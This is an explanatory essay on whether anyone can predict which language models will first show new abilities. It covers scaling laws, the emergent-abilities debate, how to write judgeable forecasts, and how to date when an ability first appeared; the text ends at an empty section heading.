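# Testing whether anyone can predict which language models will first show new abilities

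## What is being predicted, and why some doubt it can be done

Forecasting the abilities of language models means predicting, before a system exists, what it will be able to do. Here, people forecast qualitative abilities, such as planning a party or breaking into a computer. A system either has such an ability or lacks it, and the ability matters in its own right, unlike a two-point gain on a test.

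A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it on huge amounts of text, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it) so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with further training.

### Loss and scaling

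Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token, measured over a large body of text that the model has not seen. The error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In bits, a probability of one half gives an error of 1, a probability of one tenth gives about 3.3, and certainty gives 0. Perplexity expresses loss on another scale. A perplexity of 10 means that the loss is the same as if the model had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

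The essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) gives rough figures for how a model's writing improves as its loss, measured in bits per character, falls. Random guessing scores 8 bits. A model that has learned only how common each letter is gets to about 5, and one that can spell gets to 3 or 4 but still writes gibberish. Near 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, and between 1 and 2 they can pass for human writing for a few lines. People predicting the next character reach about 0.7.

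The later steps in this progression reduce the loss very little. Suppose one model picks "he" or "she" at random after a woman's name and another always gets it right. Any reader would notice the difference at once, but Gwern estimates that it changes the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character.

Scaling means training with more computing power, more text and more parameters. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare the three to ingredients in a chemical reaction, because the loss keeps improving when all three increase together but the gains stall when one is in short supply. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the relationship between loss and computing power is a straight line over several orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore train small models and extend the line to predict roughly what loss a far larger model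 will reach.

Gwern did this calculation for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. The published formula was loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where C is the computing power used for training. It gives a loss of about 1.73 for GPT-3 and about 1.24 for a successor trained with a thousand times the computing power. Gwern wrote "I don't know" about what that successor would be able to do, and "Not that I know of" about whether anyone else knew.

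A model's loss can be predictable even when its individual abilities are not. Ganguli and colleagues compare the loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to the weather on one day. Any one task makes up a tiny fraction of the text that a model predicts, so performance on it can rise sharply while the average loss barely changes.

### Abilities that arrive abruptly

The standard term, "emergent abilities", comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and conclude that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

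Three-digit addition in GPT-3 is an older but classic example of an ability that appears abruptly as models grow. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in a range of sizes, and Ganguli and colleagues report that every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have seen accuracy stay near zero across several orders of magnitude, with no sign of where it would start to rise. Gopher, a model from Google's sister company DeepMind, showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. It scored under 30% below 6 billion parameters, where guessing earns 25%, and 60% at 280 billion.

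### Gwern's dialogue

In his essay, Gwern had already complained that nobody, as far as he knew, had quantitatively predicted where GPT-3's ability to learn a new task from a few examples would appear. A footnote from December 2020 adds that almost no researcher would go on record about what models of 1, 10 or 100 trillion parameters would be able to do. In late 2021, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to find something to bet on. In an online discussion that grew out of those attempts, Gwern turned the complaint into an imagined dialogue in which one speaker forecasts AI by extending the loss curve and the other asks what the curve is good for.

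The questioner admires the straight line and asks at what loss a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet. The forecaster has no idea, and can only extend the line a little further. The questioner then asks more modest questions: when models will solve Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to; at what size models begin to learn from a few examples; what ability will come next, after models of around a hundred billion parameters turned out to program rather well; and how much money another small drop in the loss would be worth. The forecaster can't answer any of these, but can give a price for the chips. When the questioner asks for written predictions, the forecaster refuses to write any, says other people could but are too busy, and knows of nobody who wrote any down before GPT-3.

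This doubt combines two complaints. The first is that nobody has a table that converts loss into abilities. The second is that if people write nothing down beforehand, nobody can check a later claim that GPT-3 was roughly what someone expected, even if the claim is true.

In the same discussion, defenders of trend lines fairly replied that people who forecast AI seldom stop at the loss and usually extend scores on tasks they care about. They also pointed out that a missing prediction damages a theory only if its holders predicted something else. Gwern had done a little of this extending too, guessing by eye from the graphs in the 2020 essay that models would beat many benchmarks, including a large set of Winograd-style puzzles, by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. This was a forecast of test scores, and it left open what a model that passes the tests could do for anyone.

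In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published something like the table that Gwern's questioner wanted, though only for the past. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives the company's record of loss on its internal code. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could productively use chain-of-thought reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering). What Pachocki calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more of them between 0.70 and 0.68, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

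*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would fall where on that axis. Nobody can prove a claim that broad, but Pachocki is about as well placed as anyone to know, and his admission covers both the levels already passed and the next one.

### Do the jumps come from the scoring?

Another reply to the doubters is that there was less to predict than it seemed. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many jumps result from all-or-nothing scoring. For example, a ten-step task might count as solved only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the task with probability p^10.

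| Chance of getting one step right (p) | Chance of getting all ten right (p^10) | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Between p = 0.7 and p = 0.95, the model goes from almost always failing to succeeding more than half the time. The right-hand column shows the same improvement as a steady decline in mistakes. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will score zero on a hundred questions about nine times in ten, and a researcher will conclude that it cannot do the task.

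Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls with model size as (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), and the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is that number raised to the power L. They concede that errors on neighbouring tokens are not independent, but the resulting curves have the right shape.

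They then had the GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted only exact answers as correct, performance on the longer sums showed the familiar jump. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each of the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models gave exact answers more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, over 92% of the jumps that earlier researchers had marked by hand occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules, which required either an exact match with the right answer or the top probability on the right option. The team also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

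This is good evidence that the small models were improving all along, even though the original scores didn't show it. It is weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted when those scores would rise, because the team was re-scoring models that already existed. A year earlier, Wei and colleagues had found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while accuracy was still near chance, but this did not enable them to predict the scale at which accuracy would rise sharply.

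Wei (2023), in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, adds that the harsh score is often the one people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is no use to them. Wei agrees that a smooth substitute would be valuable if it could predict the harsh score, but he had seen no substantial evidence of one doing so. He also notes that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of the computing power, while some behaviours remained unpredictable even from models with half of it.

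Some jumps remain even under continuous scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) re-scored MMLU and a similar Chinese exam using the probability the model gave the correct option, and then using the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. On both measures, performance stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, lists other tasks where the jump remains under such scores, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), whether emergence is sudden was still in dispute in October 2026.

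The most serious objection for forecasting is that smooth measures are chosen in hindsight. Matthew Barnett (2023) shared the mirage paper on the forum LessWrong, arguing that if abilities are predictable, people could forecast dangerous ones. A critic in the thread replied that anyone can find a smooth measure after seeing the results, but that it is hard to know beforehand which one to pick. Accuracy was the natural choice for people who weren't thinking about scaling, while edit distance on tokens was introduced later to explain away a jump. By this critic's account, each jump that disappeared had needed a different measure.

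A defender of the paper answered that partial credit for a nearly correct answer is not an exotic idea, and that researchers may have overlooked it only because teachers rarely mark students that way. The defender also proposed testing whether progress on most benchmarks stays smooth when measured with the same two measures, edit distance and the Brier score. This is the right kind of answer because it makes a prediction in advance, but the prediction is about the shape of a curve. Later in the discussion, a commenter asked what the new measures had successfully predicted in the two and a half years since.

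The table above also shows that with p at 0.95, a ten-step task succeeds 60% of the time and a fifty-step task 8% of the time. Someone who knows the number of steps and the trend in p can foresee the jump quite well. The number of steps is obvious for addition but unclear for planning a party. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak makes this point with the example of an athlete whose jumping height grows steadily with training. The athlete's chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply, and anyone who can measure the height can predict that rise. But Barak argues that people do not know how to break many real tasks into simpler parts until some system has solved them.

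### Whether, when, at what scale, and in which system

Whether an ability appears suddenly is therefore a separate question from whether anyone can predict it. One participant in the LessWrong thread compared the claim that models will suddenly become competent hackers at 10^28 training operations with the claim that they will do so at some unknown level. Only the first claim gives any warning of the jump, and even it leaves out the date and whose model it will be.

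Even predicting whether an ability will appear at all can be hard. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause and suggested training one that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which didn't have that change, later beat chance when it was scaled up from 62 to 540 billion parameters, as Wei and colleagues recount.

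The scale at which an ability appears also varies between models. Simple arithmetic improved sharply in GPT-3 at about 2 × 10^22 training operations, and in Google's LaMDA at about 10^23, five times as many. Gopher needed 280 billion parameters to do well on MMLU, while Chinchilla, a later DeepMind model, did well with 70 billion and a similar amount of computing power. One method of teaching models to follow instructions made models of 8 billion parameters worse and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers later produced the same behaviour in smaller models of a different design.

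A forecaster who knew the scale at which an ability would appear would still need to know when someone would pay to train a model at that scale, and whether another method would produce the ability sooner. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Zvi attributes the company's progress in that time almost entirely to reasoning and other training added after the text-prediction stage. Anyone who had tied each new ability to a new level of loss would have expected few new abilities in those years.

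Predicting which system will be first is harder still, because it depends on what particular companies decide to build and what people think to test. Ganguli and colleagues note that whole areas of competence can stay unknown until a user happens to type the right input. OpenAI noticed when its models became able to do research-level mathematics because its staff had been giving them open problems for more than a year. Pachocki expects other abilities to follow and warns that "we may not be testing for them today".

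## How to write a prediction about an ability so that it can be judged

Gwern's questioner wanted predictions in writing. A written prediction only helps if people who disagree about AI can later agree on whether it came true. To do that, they need rules, which forecasters call resolution criteria. Most people who predict abilities leave out most of these rules because the task seems clear until a system partly succeeds at it.

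### The least impressive thing that can't be done

In 2017 Yudkowsky described a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment they were very confident nobody would manage in the next two years. After a silence, two panellists tentatively named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles from Gwern's dialogue. Systems were then getting 50 to 60% of the puzzles right, and the prediction was that none would reach "80, 90%" within two years, whatever techniques people used.

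Yudkowsky thought that anyone who could say what AI would not do for decades should have had some easy predictions ready about the next two years. He took the panel's silence as a sign that its members had no detailed model of progress, though he credited them with realising, once asked, how little they could rule out.

The Winograd prediction held. In October 2017, Yudkowsky reckoned that it had about a year left to run. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) dates a score of 72.5% on the standard set of 273 questions to May 2019. One system scored 89.0% on a related set that June, and another scored 90.1% on the standard set in November. If those results had come a year earlier, people would have had to argue about whether the pass mark was 80% or 90%, and which set of questions counted. Yudkowsky had already pointed to a 2017 paper with a score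 of up to 70%, but Kocijan and colleagues describe the May 2019 system as the first to do much better than chance.

Hector Levesque, who proposed the test, wanted the puzzles to measure common sense, so he required sentences that people understand at once and that a program can't interpret by counting which words occur together. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the people who developed the test with him, concede that these conditions were hard to check. For example, nobody had specified which collection of text to count the words in. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned them that engineers would find tricks for the puzzles without solving the problem of understanding, and they now agree with him. A forecaster can therefore correctly predict when a model will reach a given score without predicting anything about the ability the test was meant to measure.

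It is harder to say when the ability in the dishwasher prediction arrived. In January 2026 the robotics company Figure released a video of a humanoid robot that, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, emptied and refilled a dishwasher in four minutes without human help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* counts 61 actions in a row but notes that there are no figures for errors. Futurism's *New Helix Video Shows Robot Loading and Unloading Dishwasher Pretty Damn Well* says nobody knows how the robot would do in a messier kitchen. The ability arrived about seven years after the deadline if one good video is enough, but it may not have arrived yet if the panellist meant any kitchen on any day.

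A prediction about robots must also rule out hidden human help. In MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026), a humanoid robot cleaned an apartment while employees of its operator, Tau, steered it from a few miles away. Tau is open about this, but a judge who saw only the robot could easily credit it with the employees' skill. Loading a dishwasher was nevertheless a good choice of task, since as late as December 2026 *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) counted folding a single towel among the trickiest things that robots were learning to do.

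### The GPT-4 thread

In August 2022, a LessWrong user asked Yudkowsky's question again, this time about a single system, in a thread called *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do*. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4, and the user knew nothing certain about its size or design. Roughly thirty predictions followed, some with probabilities. After the release in March 2023, readers came back and tested some of them on GPT-4 or on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran a version of it. The thread shows what happens when forecasters each choose their own rules for judging a prediction, or forget to set any.

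One commenter was 65% confident that GPT-4 couldn't reverse short strings of English text character by character. GPT-3 garbled them. The commenter didn't define "short" until a few days before the release, then settled on about 80 characters and added that success at 50 wouldn't be very surprising. The length matters a good deal because a model that gets each character right 99% of the time, independently, will reverse a 50-character string perfectly 61% of the time and a 100-character string 37% of the time.

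The prediction also had no pass mark. Testers got some sentences back perfectly reversed and others with a few letters out of place. The commenter then tried a sentence about rhododendrons and Nepal, and both of those words came back misspelt. The commenter was still impressed and judged the prediction wrong, though a stricter judge could have judged it right. Another commenter put odds of 4 to 1 on GPT-4 being unable to write limericks that "reliably" rhyme and scan. When shown a limerick from Bing, this commenter agreed that it rhymed and scanned well enough, but then tried some more, decided that they didn't scan reliably, and claimed the win.

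Another prediction was that GPT-4 would fail to multiply five-digit numbers and would get the middle digits wrong. Asked to work out 12345 × 13579 step by step, GPT-4 gave 167,461,605. The right answer is 167,632,755, so the first three digits and the last one were correct and the five digits between them were wrong, as the commenter had said. But another reader got the right answer by telling GPT-4, in three successive prompts, to multiply the second number by each digit of the first, then to check the results and add the right number of zeros to each, and finally to add them up one at a time.

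It's hard to say whether this ability was GPT-4's or the reader's, because GPT-4 did all the arithmetic but the reader supplied the method and broke it into stages. The commenter had ruled out running a program and had included step-by-step reasoning in the prediction, but hadn't mentioned a person guiding the steps. Somebody had raised the same difficulty in an earlier thread, *what will gpt 4 be incapable of*, by asking how anyone would know that they had given the model "the right prompt". Finding that prompt is part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. One clumsy attempt doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, so a prediction of failure needs a limit on how hard people may try.

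Tools can make a prediction fail for uninteresting reasons. One person was 90% sure that GPT-4 would not know today's date, then lowered this to 80% when someone pointed out that a rival model could already look things up on the web. OpenAI later put the date into the hidden text that the model receives before each conversation, and the forecaster conceded. Another participant had said beforehand that such a trick would be totally uninteresting. Neither had specified whether the prediction was about the model alone or the model plus its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

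A commenter called Omid made a more careful prediction. Omid gave 70% odds that GPT-4 would be unable to explain how chess strategy would change if a pawn's first move could take it up to six squares forward. The comment included sample answers that would pass, such as that players would have to guard their home rank against early promotions, and some that would fail, such as "the pawns become more powerful". The prediction was still hard to judge, because Omid hadn't named a judge or said how many good points an answer needed, and nobody could look up the truth about a game that had never been played. GPT-3 gave a much better answer once a reader's prompt explained why the obvious one wouldn't do, and Bing later produced three fluent answers of mixed quality. One reader checked a GPT-3 answer claim by claim and found some of it right, some trivial and some doubtful.

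Omid also gave 90% odds that within two years no AI would beat a human at this game without having trained on it. A reader asked what would happen if a chess program spent twenty minutes playing the new version against itself while its human opponent spent twenty minutes thinking. The program's self-play is training by any technical definition, but the human is practising too.

The most confident predictions were about AI research. One commenter assigned 95% to each of several claims, including that GPT-4's ideas for improving itself would always strike an AI researcher as very unlikely to work. A critic objected to the absolute wording, because a model that makes enough suggestions will eventually make a good one. The commenter then explained that "always" meant ten times out of ten, and that GPT-4 would not be worth using for this if fewer than 1 in 200 of its ideas were valuable.

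Ten attempts are too few to test that claim. A model whose ideas are valuable one time in 200 would produce ten worthless ideas in a row 95% of the time. A model whose ideas are valuable one time in 20, ten times the commenter's threshold, would still do so 60% of the time and would look useless. The claim also depends on which researcher judges the ideas, and on whether that researcher tries them or only reads them.

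Even puzzles with a definite answer need a competent judge. GPT-4 failed a puzzle about a small game of removing pebbles from a grid. A reader later tried the puzzle again and reported that GPT-4 now solved it. Someone else had to point out that the model's answer was wrong, because it said the first player wins when the second player does.

### Why modest tasks near even odds teach more

One participant called the multiplication prediction the best in the thread so far, because the task really was unimpressive and the participant thought GPT-4 had close to a 50% chance of failing. One can measure the surprise in an outcome in bits, using the probability the forecaster gave it. At 50%, either outcome carries 1 bit. If the forecaster gives success a 2% chance, a success carries 5.6 bits but a failure carries only 0.03. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the average is 0.14 bits, about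 a seventh of what the 50% question yields.

The difference is larger when the aim is to compare forecasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a grand feat a 2% chance and another gives it 4%. If it doesn't happen, the evidence favours the first forecaster by a factor of 0.98/0.96, or about 1.02. If they give a modest task 70% and 30%, either outcome favours one of them by 7 to 3. It would take about forty grand questions, all ending in failure, to distinguish the forecasters as well as one modest question does. For the same reason, *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024) yielded little information from its 489 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus. They put the chance at about 1%, and the answer was no.

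Forecasters have to disagree about a task for its outcome to show who is better at forecasting. If everyone says 50%, the outcome only teaches them something about AI. Modest tasks, such as reversing a sentence, have the further drawback that few people care about them. The companion thread *What's the Most Impressive Thing That GPT-4 Could Plausibly Do?* instead invited people to name impressive feats with a probability of only about 5%. It used text reversal as an example of something that would be surprising but not impressive. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra has since tried a compromise, pairing forecasts at 80% with forecasts at 20%.

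In *gpt-4 prediction*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2022) refused to take part in a thread of predictions about GPT-4. One possible prediction was that GPT-4 would be unable to read Morse code, since no earlier version of GPT could, but the blogger had no reason to think the ability would arrive after GPT-4 rather than with it. The blogger also points out that whether a model "has" an ability can depend on irrelevant details of phrasing, and that if enough people guess, some will guess correctly and gain an undeserved reputation for insight.

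This is a good argument against reading much into one prediction, but a weaker one against writing many, since a forecaster with no insight should do no better over a long series than anyone else who guesses. nostalgebraist went on to forecast that for at least a year GPT-4 would see roughly the same kind and amount of serious use as GPT-3, and declined to define this closely on the grounds that readers knew what was meant. In a late addition, nostalgebraist noted that OpenAI was expecting dramatic revenue growth in 2023 and 2024, and wrote that either this or the forecast would almost certainly come true, but not both. Revenue is easy to check, but it measures something slightly different from serious use. It could soar because millions of people bought chatbot subscriptions, even if businesses went on using the model to write the same advertising copy.

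### Rules that bettors and question writers have used

People with money or reputation at stake have worked out better rules for several of these problems. A common approach to tools is to copy the conditions that humans face. In the discussion under *AI forecasting two years in*, someone explained that a forecast on a set of maths competition problems had banned calculators because the competitions do, and because with one the test would mostly have measured whether a model can set up a simple script. The same person thought a calculator would be fine for MMLU, since many of the exams behind it allow one.

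Limits on training are harder to enforce, because a model may have seen the answers without anyone intending it. GPT-4 did better on problems from the programming site Project Euler that appeared more often on the code-sharing site GitHub, but only if the problems were published before its training data ended. The simplest remedy is to use problems that don't exist yet. *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) solve...*, a question about Project Euler on the prediction market Manifold, counted only problems published after the model's release. Another Manifold question, *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, about the international programming olympiad, required the most recent contest, the human time limit and no internet access, but set no limit on computing power within that time.

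Forecasters can reasonably allow or forbid deliberate training on the task itself, but if they forbid it, they need some way to find out whether it happened. One participant in the GPT-4 thread excluded a model trained on tens of thousands of made-up board games, but only OpenAI would have known whether GPT-4 had been trained that way.

A deadline such as "by 2025" is ambiguous because it can mean either the beginning or the end of the year. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had "by 2025" in its title until July 2024, when its creator changed this to "by the end of 2025" with the market already open. The market tracked a disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano, and the answer would be yes if either of them acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. This short rule works between people who trust each other, but read literally, it lets the one who gains from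 a yes declare it.

The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage set more elaborate terms for a bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus describes a panel of judges, acceptable to both sides, who have broad discretion and may take months to decide. A task counts if it is technically feasible at modest cost, even if nobody has tried it. The terms suggest a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work as a modest cost. This prevents a prediction from failing only because nobody was interested in the task, but the judges may have to decide whether AI could have done something it never did.

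### By date, by model, by scale or by order

The most common question is whether any system will do something by a certain date. It gives the most useful kind of warning, but the answer also depends on whether anyone pays for the training, attempts the task and publishes the result, and on whether the chosen test stays in use. People may also dispute which system was first. Lawrence (2023), in *When will a Chinese entity develop a model surpassing GPT-4's few-shot performance*, asked Metaculus users about MMLU scores from prompts that contain a few solved examples. Sixty-four people made forecasts, but the question was annulled in September 2025. Judging such a narrow question requires someone to keep testing new models in exactly that format, which nobody is obliged to do.

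Naming the model in a prediction removes most of the uncertainty about timing, so the prediction mainly tests whether the forecaster understands what the next round of training will bring. The name has to identify one version, because developers keep changing their models after release. For this reason, *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023), a game in which players guess which questions GPT-4 can answer, specifies GPT-4 as it was at launch.

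The question also has to be asked before people can test the model for the ability. Metaculus' *When will GPT-4 be announced?* (2022) records the announcement as 14 March 2023. Two days later the site opened *Will GPT-4 exhibit a capability jump for Leetcode questions before 2024?* (2023), about a collection of programming puzzles. By then anyone with access could test what GPT-4 did at launch, so forecasters could only predict what later changes or better prompting might add. The 47 forecasters gave a jump an 8% chance, and the answer was no. A question about a "jump" also has to give a starting score and a size, so that forecasters can be sure they are predicting the same thing.

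A third possibility is to predict the scale at which an ability will appear. In the earlier thread about GPT-4, one person wrote that the model would still multiply too inaccurately to do anyone's taxes, but that "three more scalings" should be enough. This kind of prediction comes closest to what Gwern's questioner was asking for, and it would remain a fair test if a developer postponed a model by a year. But it needs a unit of scale, and if the developer won't publish how much computing it used, people must estimate the amount. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* prices a training run at the lowest of the current rates at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, corrected for inflation. For a run more than two years old, it also adjusts for the falling price of computing, by 30% a year or by a credible estimate, whichever favours the other side of the bet.

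Finally, forecasters can bet on which of two abilities will come first. *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models* (2022), a post by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that more people should study models purely by watching how they behave. A commenter, William_S, suggested that such people could test themselves by betting that models will reach X% on task A before they reach Y% on task B. Shlegeris replied that things like this were reasonable but perhaps too hard and high-level for many of the questions he cared about, such as how much less reliably a model repeats a name from 100 tokens back than from 50.

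Bets on which of two abilities will appear first deserve more use. If progress speeds up or slows down across the board, both dates move but the order stays the same, so the bet isolates a forecaster's sense of which abilities are hard for models. That sense is easy to get wrong. For example, nostalgebraist points out that GPT-3 needed more scale to learn fairly simple arithmetic than to become a skilled translator between many pairs of languages. The main practical problem is ties, since one new model may pass both marks on the day of its release. The bettors should agree in advance to call that a draw, or to compare how far the model exceeds each mark. A bet on order also gives no date, so it's little use to someone who needs to know when to prepare.

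### One prediction, rewritten

The text-reversal forecast is a convenient one to repair, because the task is simple and a computer can check the answers. Written out before GPT-4's release, it might have looked like this:

| What to fix | Rule |
|---|---|
| Claim | GPT-4 will fail the test below (probability 65%). |
| Task | Reverse an English sentence of 75 to 85 characters, including spaces and punctuation. The judge draws 50 sentences at random from news articles published after the model's release. |
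| Pass mark | At least 45 of the 50 exactly right, with one attempt each. A single wrong character makes an answer wrong. |
| Prompts | One prompt for all 50 sentences, chosen before the judge draws them. It may include solved examples and tell the model to work in steps. Anyone may propose prompts for a month after release, and the one that does best on 50 practice sentences goes forward. Nobody may intervene during an answer. |
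| Tools | None: no running of code and no web access. |
| Training | General training of any kind is allowed. If OpenAI discloses before the test that it trained the model specifically to reverse text, the question is void. |
| Model | The first model that OpenAI releases to the public under the name GPT-4, in the version available on the first day. If there is none by the end of 2023, the question is void. |
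| Judge | A named person with no stake in the result, who compares the answers by computer and publishes all of them. |
| Deadline | The judge runs the test within two months of release. |

A model that reverses 80% of such sentences in the long run would pass this test about 5% of the time, and one that reverses 95% would pass 96% of the time. Between those two rates luck still matters, but the judge could reduce its effect by drawing more sentences. The rule about training depends on OpenAI being candid, and no wording can change that. Some other choices are arbitrary, and another forecaster might prefer 50 characters or allow three attempts. Either change could alter the right probability, so the forecaster has to settle the rules before writing down 65%.

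## How to decide which system had an ability first

With rules like these, a judge can tell whether one model passes one test. To judge a forecast about when an ability will appear, or in whose system, the judge also has to date the ability's onset, the moment some system first had it. Nobody sees that moment, because people only see a system succeed on the day they happen to test it.

Suppose the best model available fails a test in January and a newer one passes it in March. If both tests were fair, the ability first appeared between those dates. Statisticians call a date censored when they know only that it came before, after or between other dates. If one forecaster predicted early February and another predicted late February, these two tests can't show which was closer. If nobody ran the January test, the March success gives only the latest possible date, and the true one may be much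 earlier.

### Abilities that nobody had noticed

The simplest reason the recorded date for an ability can be too late is that nobody had tested for it earlier. On 1 July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of biological risks from language models. Most of the biosecurity experts who took part expected that no model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. By the time the study came out, OpenAI's o3 had done so. Anyone who writes a forecasting question about an ability should first test the best current models and give forecasters the scores, so that they don't have to guess what those models can do.

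A badly run test can miss an ability that a system already has. In May 2022, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google put the words "Let's think step by step" before the answers of an existing version of GPT-3. Its score on a set of arithmetic word problems rose from 18% to 79%, and on a harder set from 10% to 41%. They hadn't changed the model, so it must have had the ability before anyone found the phrase. Google researchers had shown a few months earlier that worked examples in the prompt have a similar effect.

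When a new prompt reveals an ability in an older model, it's debatable whether to date the ability from the prompt or from the model. Someone preparing for misuse might reasonably use the prompt's date, because an ability that nobody knows how to bring out can't help or harm anyone. Someone studying how abilities grow with scale needs the model's date. A prediction should therefore state whether it covers only the elicitation methods known at the time or also later ones.

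The problem has not gone away as models have improved. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test setup if it leaves out how the testers prompted and equipped the model. The paper cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on tasks in which a model acts over many steps. On some of these tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. If this is common, the system that seems to have had an ability first may only be the one whose testers tried hardest to elicit it.

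Even a developer's own training can leave some of an ability unused. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested models on guessing a blogger's gender from the text, a task at which models trained only to predict text are far better than people. Neither prompts containing people's guesses nor commercial further training brought out all of this skill. The paper's method has the model label the examples itself and looks for a set of labels that fit together. The method did no better than chance when the researchers preferred poems that mention the sun but didn't tell the model, so a model can fail a test because it lacks information about what the testers want.

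*Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) offers weaker evidence. By default, three models did not propose solutions outside ordinary cause and effect, but when asked to, they did so in 80 to 87% of trials. There were only 90 of these trials, and they were exploratory. The result also concerns what models volunteer, which is closer to a habit than to a limit on their abilities.

One good success settles the late end of the interval, but the early end is always provisional because it depends on a failure.

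A company may also know about an ability for months before anyone else does. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, the same month the LessWrong user invited predictions about its limits, and released it in March 2023. Many people in that thread were predicting the results of tests that OpenAI's staff could already have run. The release date is the right one for questions about what the public will see, but GPT-4's was about seven months too late for questions about when AI gained an ability.

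### Successes that prove less than they seem to

A success can also make the date too early. If someone or something else did the hard part, the system may not have the ability yet.

The help may come from a scaffold, from a person, like the reader who talked GPT-4 through a multiplication, or from another system. In January 2026 OpenAI and the startup Harmonic said that two of their AI systems had together solved one of the Erdős problems, a large collection of open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A forecast that named only one of the companies would have been hard to score as correct.

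The same result raised the question of whether the answer was already in the training data. Metz reports in *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* that some mathematicians pointed out it was not very different from earlier work by people. The mathematician Terence Tao compared the AI to a clever student who has memorised everything for the test. In an earlier and plainer case, in October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, when it had in fact found existing solutions in the literature. A website had listed the problems as open only because its maintainer didn't know of a solution. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it is a different ability from proving a theorem.

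Finally, a system may succeed only now and then. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a team that makes ten attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing a success, while a team that makes 500 has a 99% chance. The second team is likely to report the ability first, even if both use the same model. Whether one success in a hundred should count depends on how much harm the failures do. That rate would be unacceptable for a robot surgeon, but it can be enough in mathematics, because a proof checker such as Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every logical step, can reject the failures. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that a model may produce thousands of flawed arguments before it produces a proof that passes.

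### Gold at the 2025 olympiad

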